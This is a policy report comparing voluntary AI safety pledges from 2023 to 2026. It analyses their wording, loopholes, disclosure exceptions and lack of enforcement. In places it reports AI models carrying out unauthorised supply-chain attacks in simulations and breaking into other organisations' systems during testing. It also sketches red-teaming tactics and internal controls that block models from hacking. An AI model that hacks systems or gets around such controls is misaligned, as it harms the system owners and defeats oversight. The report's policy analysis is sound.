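# Voluntary AI safety pledges and industry safety groups, and whether they can include civil society and open evaluation

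## How AI companies came to make shared safety promises

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made a series of public safety promises, including to test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish what they find and guard the models against theft. These promises are called voluntary commitments, or pledges, because no law required them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set to the Biden administration in July 2023. The most recent are an accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles convened in Scotland. Several of the companies also fund a nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, through which they share safety practices.

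Governments turned to pledges because they are quicker to secure than laws. The Biden White House called in the heads of four AI companies in May 2023 and had written promises from seven by late July. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes those promises as a "bridge to government action". The companies had their own reason to make shared promises, because a firm that slows down alone to test its models may lose ground to rivals that don't.

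Three years later, the US Congress still has not passed a law to replace the voluntary pledges. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the September 2026 accord as a stopgap for federal legislation on which Congress is deadlocked and which President Trump, who brokered the accord, opposes. In Britain, ministers deliberately set out to understand the models before regulating them, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presents a state testing body as the step that would inform later rules.

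### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The threshold rises as models improve. The promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covered only models more powerful overall than the leading systems of that summer, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which newer models have since far surpassed.

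An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Red-teaming is less orderly. People act as attackers and try any trick they can think of to make a model misbehave. A chemist might spend several days trying to get a recipe for a nerve agent from a chatbot, first asking outright, then posing as a safety inspector, then splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. Red-teaming usually produces a list of weaknesses rather than a score, so its results are harder to compare across models, but it can find problems that nobody thought to test for.

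A safety framework is a document a company publishes to explain which risks it tests for and what it will do at set danger levels. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is one example. If one danger level were a model that could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, the company would explain how it would detect that ability, which safeguards it would add and when it would hold the model back. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks in the Seoul commitments of May 2024. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also promised "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

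A system card is a report that a company publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to publish a similar report with every significant new release, covering the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

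Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and examines leading models before and after their release. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, also began as an AI Safety Institute. It was then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. A typical piece of the center's work, listed on NIST's page *Center for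 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download.

CAISI is much the weaker of the two bodies. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could lead officials to soften findings in deference to the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and prominence. This matters for the pledges because the public learns little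 from a promise of government testing if the government doesn't publish the results.

Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions, consumer groups and independent research nonprofits. In July 2023, the month the seven companies made their promises, Vice President Harris met consumer protection, labor and civil rights leaders to discuss the risks of AI. The commitments came from the companies, which promised to "engage closely" with civil society, governments and academia "as appropriate".

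### What separates a pledge from a standard, a contract and a law

A technical standard describes how to do something well, but it doesn't commit anyone to doing it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for example, is draft guidance open for public comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A company may follow or ignore such guidance, but it has made a pledge only if it publicly promises to follow it.

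A contract ties named parties to each other, and as a rule only those parties can enforce it. The testing agreements between CAISI and the companies come closest to a contract. In May 2026 CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. It had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated those to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The two sides could make those changes between themselves, whereas the public, having heard the original wording of a promise made to it, can at least in principle object when that wording changes. NIST describes the agreements as voluntary, so they are unlike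 ordinary commercial contracts that carry a penalty for walking away.

A law binds a company whether or not it has signed anything, and people may be able to sue under it even if the company never promised them anything. In 2026, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm brought a class action against OpenAI over a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They allege that OpenAI broke California's computer fraud law and argue that the autonomous nature of the incident does not excuse the company.

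In the United States, a company that advertises a voluntary safety promise while ignoring it could in theory face a case under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. But someone would have to show that the company broke the promise, and with many pledges this is surprisingly hard.

### Six questions to ask of any pledge

How hard it is depends mostly on the wording. Six questions bring out the differences:

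1. Who promises?
2. What exactly do they promise?
3. When does the duty apply?
4. What evidence must they show?
5. Who checks?
6. What follows a breach?

In July 2023 the seven companies committed to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", according to the fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). This commitment requires some outside testing, but otherwise it has similar gaps to a simple promise to test models before release.

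In a company's pledge, "we" may mean the parent company, the laboratory that trains the model or the cloud business that sells it. Names also change. Google made the 2023 commitments, while the testing agreement of May 2026 is with Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Zhipu.ai signed in Seoul and now trades as Z.ai. A better opening for a pledge would be "Company A, every firm it controls and any successor will test their models before release."

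"Test" is worse, because typing questions into a chatbot for an afternoon counts as a test. In the longer text of their 2023 promises, the companies partly fixed this by naming subjects for red-teaming, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to copy itself. But a list of subjects doesn't specify which tests to run or what counts as a bad result. Company A could specify both by citing its safety framework, but it could also rewrite the framework after training began. The Seoul signatories expressly kept the freedom to change their approaches, provided they explain why in public. So the clause should specify which version of the framework applies: "will run, on every frontier model, the biological, chemical and cyber tests in the safety framework that it had published when training began".

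The timing of risk assessments matters because a company may let its own staff or a few favoured customers use a model for months before the official release, and may alter the model afterwards. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, but each company judges what is appropriate. At the Bletchley summit of November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to give the British institute that access by late April 2024. If such a promise has no date, an observer can't tell whether a company has broken it or is just slow to keep it. Company A might therefore add "before anyone outside the development team uses the model, and again for each new version number". It could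 still avoid some assessments, since it decides which changes get a new version number.

A company could do all of this without the public learning anything, so the clause has to require evidence. Real pledges tend to include exceptions to disclosure. In 2023 the companies promised to report on dangerous capabilities only as far as they could responsibly disclose them, and the Seoul text has an exception for some sensitive commercial information. There are good reasons to keep some results private, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But a company can still say that it has withheld something. Company A would promise to publish "each test, its date and its result on the day of release, with a list of anything withheld and the reason".

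If the company itself checks that the report is true, outsiders still have to trust the company. An external evaluator helps only if it can see enough and is free to speak. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. This is a serious offer of access, but access does not by itself give evaluators the right to publish, and the invented clause needs both.

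What remains is the breach, on which pledges are usually thinnest. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism with the September 2026 accord, and Trump called it "morally binding". A pledge cannot create a fine, but a company can bind itself in advance to do something visible and unpleasant. With that added, the full clause runs:

> Company A, every firm it controls and any successor will test every frontier model using the biological, chemical and cyber tests in the safety framework that Company A had published when the model's training began. It will finish the tests before anyone outside the development team uses the model, and repeat them for each new version number. On the day of release, it will publish each test, its date and its result, and list anything withheld and why. An evaluator that Company A does not own will have access to the company's testing records, rerun a sample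 of the tests and publish the findings without the company's consent. If Company A misses any of these steps, it will announce the failure within seven days and withdraw the model until it has fixed the problem.

Outsiders can now do most of the checking themselves by seeing whether the report came out on release day, comparing its tests with those in the framework, and reading what the evaluator published. They still can't see when staff first used the model, so the public depends on the evaluator's access to the records for that date.

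Rivals will find the longer clause harder to agree on, and a company's lawyers will like it less. It also doesn't guarantee good tests, because Company A could follow it exactly with a weak framework, and an honest evaluator would have to report that the company had kept its promise.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | Technology companies found the Partnership on AI, which also takes in civil society groups |
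| May 2023 | The White House meets the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make the 2023 White House commitments |
| July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum |
| 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability join the White House commitments |
| November 2023 | Four developers agree at the Bletchley summit to testing before deployment; Britain launches its AI Safety Institute |
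| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments |
| August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 7 February 2025 | The UK government adds further signatories to the Seoul list |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain's institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| March 2025 | Members of the Frontier Model Forum sign an agreement to share information on threats and vulnerabilities |
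| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| September 2026 | King Charles convenes AI leaders at Dumfries House; Anthropic, then OpenAI, promise outside evaluators employee-like access |
| 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House accord |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI has become CAISSI |
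| 24 November 2026 | NIST publishes its draft guidance on evaluating uplift |
| 4 December 2026 | The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, publishes the Dumfries House Principles |

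## The main pledges compared clause by clause

Apart from the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies have made five main sets of shared promises since 2023. They range from Seoul's eight numbered commitments, some detailed enough for an outsider to check, to the broad values of the Dumfries House Principles.

| Pledge | Who promised | Main duties and timing | Openness | Part for outsiders |
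| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Red-team models before major public releases; guard unreleased models against theft | A report with each significant release, including test results | Independent experts join the red-teaming; rewards for people who find flaws |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025; hold back a model if its risks can't be kept below set thresholds | A public account of how the company carries out its commitments, with two exceptions | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" |
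| AI Industry Alliance commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Set up safety teams; red-team models; secure data and infrastructure | Disclosure of safety practices | Mainly readers of what companies disclose |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Global and Indian AI companies | Study how people use AI; evaluate models in more languages and settings | Anonymised, aggregated findings about use | Policymakers receive the evidence |
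| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No list of signatories; six companies named as contributors | Prudence at the frontier; human accountability for the gravest decisions; no deadline | AI that is "transparent by design" | Civil society at the September summit; a right of appeal to a human being |

### Who wrote the pledges and who signed

The White House agreed on the 2023 text with the seven companies and published it under their names. Eight more joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. Most of the sixteen were American, and several, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were better known for business software than for the most capable models.

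The Seoul commitments drew a wider group of signatories. The British and South Korean governments announced them together, and the first sixteen signatories included Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. By its last update in February 2025, the UK government had added 01.AI and MiniMax from China and Magic and Nvidia from the United States, bringing the total to twenty. Half of the twenty had also signed the White House commitments.

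China's AI Industry Alliance organised a separate pledge in December 2024. The alliance is an industry association, but its secretariat is based in a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which ties the pledge to the state. Seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent.

The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at its AI summit in February 2026, and leading frontier companies endorsed them, according to Fortune (2026). Indian developers also took part, and Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* quotes the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, naming Sarvam and Soket among them.

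It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles hosted AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, at Dumfries House in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation then worked out the text with participants in confidential talks. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-page document with no list of signatories, and *Dumfries House Principles* (KBY Technologies) relays a report that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke only of "voluntary support".

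The second account fits the official statement better. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, and quotes George Osborne of OpenAI saying "we welcome" the principles. Welcoming a text is weaker than promising to follow it. If a company later ignored one of the principles, it could fairly reply that it had never signed them.

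The confidential drafting also makes it hard to know what civil society contributed. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, confirms that civil society representatives attended the September summit. According to Ditchley's statement, "leading voices" from civil society also attended the Buckingham Palace reception for contributors, but the statement doesn't name the groups or make clear whether they helped with the wording. The King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the talks. Without a published draft or minutes, outsiders can't tell what the disagreement was about or which side conceded.

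### What the companies promise to do, and by when

The eight White House promises cover a lot of ground. The companies agreed to:

- test their models with internal and external red-teaming
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
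- publish reports on their models
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on large problems such as climate change and disease

The red-teaming pledge applies to every major public release of a model within scope. Unusually, the companies also said how long they intended to keep their promises, which was until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the promises seem to still apply, although the companies have some room to change their minds because they stated only an intention.

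The pledge companies made at Seoul was closer to a procedure. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The company would then assess whether a model had crossed or was approaching a threshold, and explain which safeguards would bring the risk back down. It would continue to develop or deploy the model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

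Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company may still release the model if it adds safeguards, such as filters that block such requests, and concludes that they work well enough. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, summarises the duty as a promise not to develop or deploy models that exceed the thresholds, which can make it sound stricter than it is.

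The company makes every important judgment in this procedure. It picks the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether the safeguards are enough. The signatories did agree that thresholds "should" be defined with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". They also agreed that thresholds should come with an explanation and specific examples of intolerable risk. These details help outsiders criticise a threshold that is too high, but don't give them any means of lowering it.

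The Chinese commitments resemble the White House ones more than Seoul's. The companies promise to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier risks. They don't set thresholds for intolerable risk or promise to hold back a model that crosses one. Still, the overlap on testing and disclosure is considerable for companies answering to a different government.

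The two New Delhi commitments cover other subjects. The first, titled "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage" according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, asks companies to produce evidence for policymakers. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) lists jobs among the subjects. The second concerns multilingual and contextual evaluations, which test models in more languages and in the settings where people use them. This has some bearing on safety, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language that its developer tested less. Yet a company could do thorough work on both commitments without testing whether its model can help with a cyberattack.

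Three of the ten Dumfries House Principles relate most directly to frontier safety. They call for "prudence at the frontier", for human accountability "where stakes are ultimate", and for AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design". The other seven cover human progress, service to people and the environment, accountable power, the physical world, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, work, and education. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the document also tells developers to address "potential existential risks".

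Some of the text beneath the headings is more concrete. According to Faisal, only a person may decide to take a life, find someone guilty, or refuse them care or liberty. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), drawing on Politico, describes "practical implications" under each principle. One is a chance to appeal to a person against the gravest decisions that involve AI, for example in health, justice, education or security. An outsider could check fairly easily whether a hospital or school offers such an appeal. But hospitals and schools would have to provide it, and none were named among the contributors. "Prudence" comes with no test or date for the laboratories that train the models.

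### Openness and its exceptions

In 2023, companies promised model reports that need to cover dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This exception applies only when disclosure would be irresponsible, so the wording gives little support to a company that withholds an embarrassing result because it might reduce sales.

At Seoul, the companies promised openness on more subjects, but with wider exceptions. Their seventh commitment is to "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the first six. Those cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards, the procedure for a model that reaches a threshold, continued investment in all of this, and internal governance. A reader should therefore be able to learn how a company applies its framework as well as what is in it.

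A company may withhold information if disclosing it would "increase risk" or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The full sentence is ambiguous about whether the proportionality test applies to both exceptions or only to the commercial one. If it applies only to the commercial one, a company can withhold anything that increases risk, however slightly, even if the public would benefit greatly from knowing it. Almost any detailed account of a safeguard would give some help to someone trying to get around it, so on that reading the exception could cover most of what an independent expert would want to see.

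The commercial exception has a better test, which weighs the company's loss from publishing against everyone else's gain, but the company applies the test itself and nobody reviews the result. Suppose Company A finds that its filter against requests about biological weapons fails one time in twenty. Publishing the figure might send customers to a rival, but it would also give the public important information about a widely used product. The company doesn't have to list what it withholds, so outsiders may not know that it has withheld anything.

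When signatories can't publish details, they "should still share" them with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate". This is sensible in principle for dangerous information, because a government institute can review information about misuse that shouldn't be made public. But "should" is weaker than the "will" that introduces the commitments, and the company largely decides whom to trust. The clause doesn't name civil society, although the next commitment does.

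The Seoul pledge also calls for less reporting on each model than the White House pledge does. Its signatories affirmed a list of existing good practices, including public reporting on a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. This repeats the headline of the White House promise but omits the text beneath it, which required the reports to include safety evaluations and adversarial testing results. The older, more detailed promise should still count for companies that signed both, but Mistral and xAI signed only the Seoul pledge.

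The Chinese signatories promised to disclose their safety practices but did not commit to publishing a fixed set of results for every release. In New Delhi, the openness pledge covered "anonymised and aggregated insights" into how people use AI, in the minister's words as quoted by LatestLY. A labour ministry can use such figures to see which jobs are changing, but they don't show what a company has done on safety.

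The Dumfries House text applies transparency to the AI itself. A chatbot that tells users it is a machine and shows how it reached an answer might reasonably count as "transparent by design", even if its maker published no safety tests. KBY Technologies objects that almost any product could meet this principle, because nobody has defined the test for meeting it. The objection is fair when applied to the principle's heading, which is all that most readers will see.

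### What "if at all" leaves open

The White House companies agreed to use independent experts for red-teaming. They also agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or to add AI to their existing bug bounties. But their promise to engage with civil society concerned the forum in which companies would share standards, and it gave no group a seat there or a say in whether a model was ready for release.

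The eighth and last Seoul commitment is the only clause in the first two pledges that connects civil society directly with judging a company's safety work. The companies promise to "explain how, if at all, external actors" are involved, and give as examples "governments, civil society, academics, and the public". The explanation has to cover three things:

1. assessing the risks of the company's models
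2. judging whether its safety framework is adequate
3. judging how well the company keeps to that framework

Because of the words "if at all", this promise only requires a company to say whether it involves outsiders. The company can keep it by writing "No external actors are involved." If those words were removed, the company could hardly keep the promise without involving somebody, because it would otherwise have no involvement to explain.

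The signatories also affirmed "internal and external red-teaming" as a good practice, which narrows this loophole a little. A company that had no outsiders test its models would struggle to reconcile that with the rest of the pledge, whatever it wrote under the eighth commitment. Companies therefore have the most room to leave outsiders out when assessing the quality of the framework and their own record of following it. The public most needs independent judgment on these two matters. A red-teamer can show that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, but may never learn whether the framework required the company to delay the release.

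Companies can also choose which outsiders to involve. "Such as" introduces examples, so a company could deal only with its home government and still have something to report, without approaching any civil society group. "Involved" could mean that a university team studied a model for six months and published its findings, or that a paid consultant read a draft framework under a confidentiality agreement. The companies didn't promise to name the outsiders, describe their access or publish their conclusions.

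The explanation promised in the eighth commitment may not have to be public. The seventh commitment promises public transparency only on the first six, and the heading above the seventh and eighth refers to transparency towards "external actors, including governments". The natural place for the explanation is the published safety framework. A company that gave it only to a ministry would go against the spirit of the text, but the wording doesn't clearly rule this out.

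The clause still has some value. A public admission that no outsider checks a company's compliance is useful to journalists, investors and the company's own staff, and it makes firms easier to compare. The phrase may also have made it easier for sixteen companies of very different sizes, in several legal systems, to agree to the same text. A firmer version could have kept that flexibility while asking each company to name the outside organisations that reviewed its compliance, or to state that there were none and explain why.

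Civil society may have been included earlier, at Dumfries House, when participants were discussing what the principles should be. Once the principles were published, outsiders could only observe and judge. Ditchley offers them as values and limits "against which we might judge our choices", and anyone can make that judgment using whatever information the companies choose to release.

### What follows a breach

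None of the five pledges sets a penalty. The closest to a consequence is the Seoul signatories' duty to explain any change of approach in public. They also promised to assign roles and enough resources within the company to keep the other commitments. These duties are useful, but a company that has missed a threshold or skipped a test probably won't want to disclose it.

The British government did not push for mandatory commitments at the time. When Computer Weekly asked the department responsible whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the department answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

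Supporters of the Dumfries House Principles expect any pressure on companies to come from embarrassment. As Thesis9 puts it, campaigners and regulators now have a public text to quote if, for example, a company targets children with manipulative design. This could work for conduct that people can see, but it is less promising for what happens inside a laboratory before release. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, was glad to see the principles. But he also told the BBC that companies can no longer behave as if the decisions were theirs alone.

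### Which duties grew firmer, and which faded

The pledges became more specific about danger between July 2023 and May 2024. In the July 2023 White House pledge, companies promised to test for biological and cyber risks. By May 2024, they were promising to state in advance which results would be intolerable and what they would do in response, with a deadline for this work. They also had to explain how they chose their thresholds, which the White House pledge did not require.

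The later pledges did not build on this. Neither of the two New Delhi commitments covers thresholds, the security of model weights or withholding a dangerous model, and none of the ten Dumfries House headings calls for a safety framework or a test report. Work, education and the environment are more prominent in the newer texts than they were at Seoul. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces a similar shift across the AI summits, from the existential risks discussed at Bletchley in 2023 to real-world impact in New Delhi. The shift is understandable, because a government with hundreds of millions of people entering the labour market has good cause to ask how AI will affect jobs, and it can learn little from English-language tests about how a model behaves in Tamil.

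Neither of the 2026 texts replaced the Seoul commitments, so the older duties remain in place, but they are no longer being developed there. Detailed requirements for frameworks and model reports moved into the European Union's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily but which is based on a law. The September 2026 accord covers the companies' internal controls.

No single pledge includes all the leading developers. xAI signed at Seoul but never joined the White House commitments, which were announced the month it launched. Apple joined the White House commitments but did not sign at Seoul. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent did not sign at Seoul either, so the promise to hold back a model with intolerable risks does not cover some of the strongest Chinese developers. Of the White House, Seoul and AI Industry Alliance pledges, OpenAI signed only the first two and DeepSeek signed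 only the third.

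## The White House accord of September 2026

The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 is mainly about how a company checks its own work. Each company promised to put controls on its models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and have a committee of its board receive their reports. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had signed an order that day to make his preferred term for AI official in federal usage (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

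Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. They met after a run of incidents in which AI models being tested had got into other organisations' computer systems, and after several AI executives, most prominently Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. The accord addresses the incidents, but none of its main provisions involves slowing down. Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

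### The four layers

The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the wording. Each company is to:

1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, and that stop the models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways"
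2. "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems
3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of receiving reports from all of these people and making sure that the company fixes what they find

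Suppose Company A wants to test how well a new model can break into computers. It builds a practice network and blocks the model from reaching the internet. The block is an internal control, and so is the software that raises an alarm if the model tries to get around it. The internal team would try to get through the block and check that somebody responded to past alarms. The outside auditor would independently repeat some of those checks. The board committee would read both sets of findings and ask, for example, why a fault the team found in March was still there in June.

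A lot depends on the phrase "as intended", because if Company A designs its block badly and the block works exactly as designed, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended. Auditors of ordinary business controls evaluate both the design of controls and how effectively they operate, and Governance Authority's glossary entry *Internal Control* describes internal audit this way. An AI auditor could argue that a badly designed control isn't "robust", but a company that wanted a narrow audit could point to the wording about operation.

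The promise about hacking has a similar weakness. It covers access that is "unintended", presumably by the company, rather than access that the system's owner has not permitted. Companies have a good reason to want an exception for intended access, because they deliberately have models attack systems to find flaws. But they could still do this testing under a promise that no model would enter a system without its owner's permission.

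The accord also treats auditors and evaluators as interchangeable. Usually, an evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks whether a company's controls work and its claims are true. A company might choose a group that has tested its models for years but has never examined how a company handles alarms or staff complaints. That group would have to learn an auditor's job, because the accord calls for an assessment of the controls as well as the model.

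Beyond the four layers, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, wording that doesn't oblige anyone to support a bill, but committed to the steps regardless. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, told reporters that the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete", partly because the technology had moved on, according to Duball.

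### What financial auditing has that the accord lacks

The structure resembles the way large companies oversee their finances. Managers run controls over money, such as a rule that two people must approve every large payment. Internal auditors check that staff follow the rule, an outside accounting firm makes its own checks, and the board oversees all of this through an audit committee. The aim is reasonable assurance rather than certainty, which is a fair standard for AI too, since no audit could guarantee that a model will never misbehave.

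Borrowing this arrangement from financial auditing makes sense because large companies already know how to operate it, and it addresses the risk, which AI companies share, that executives under pressure may not want to hear bad news. But financial auditing also relies on a licensed profession, set standards, published opinions and legal liability, none of which the accord provides.

US states license the accountants who sign audits and can revoke their licences, but nobody licenses AI auditors. The accord names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out, and the wording on outside assessments doesn't explain what "independent" means. A company could hire an experienced research group, a consultancy that opened last month, or a firm that earns most of its income from selling that company other services and so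 has a strong reason to be lenient.

Financial auditors also work from written criteria. One widely used set is the COSO framework, named after the committee of sponsoring organisations that wrote it. It was issued in 1992 and updated in 2013, and the newer version has 17 principles, according to Regulatory Council's *COSO Internal Control-Integrated Framework*. Auditors who use it on the same company should look for broadly the same things, but AI auditors working under the accord might not, because the companies haven't agreed what a robust control is. The companies' regular meetings could eventually produce a shared standard, as could a planned standards authority modelled on finance.

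Under the accord, the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, which may keep the report private. Customers and the public would learn that an auditor had found a serious weakness only if the company chose to tell them. By contrast, a company listed on an American stock exchange must publish its auditor's opinion with its annual accounts. Investors read the opinion, and a bad one can damage the company.

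If an accounting firm approves misleading accounts, investors who lose money can sue it, so the firm has its own reason to stand up to a client. An AI auditor that approves a weak control mainly risks its reputation, and even that risk is small if nobody outside the audited company sees the report.

Publication would be the easiest of these four things to add. Licensing a profession takes years, and much of the liability can come only from legislators or courts. But Company A could publish its first audit, with dangerous details removed, as soon as it had one. Publication would also partly make up for the lack of a common standard, because outside experts could see what the auditor had checked and point out what it had missed.

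### How the accord answers the six questions

The accord is better than earlier pledges on who does the checking, but it is weak on almost everything that would let the public follow the result.

| Question | What the companies agreed | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who promises? | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 commitments but did not sign |
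| What exactly? | Controls, internal and external checks, and a board committee | No set danger levels and no promise to hold back a model |
| When? | Monitoring during training and deployment | No deadline for hiring an auditor or forming a committee, and no set interval between audits |
| What evidence? | Reports to the board committee | No duty to publish them |
| Who checks? | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and directors | No definition of an auditor and no named role for civil society |
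| What follows a breach? | The company is to fix the problems that its checkers find | No penalty if it doesn't |

The accord sets no deadline for appointing an outside auditor, so a company that still had none a year after signing could say it was looking for the right one. The Seoul commitments did set a date for publishing safety frameworks.

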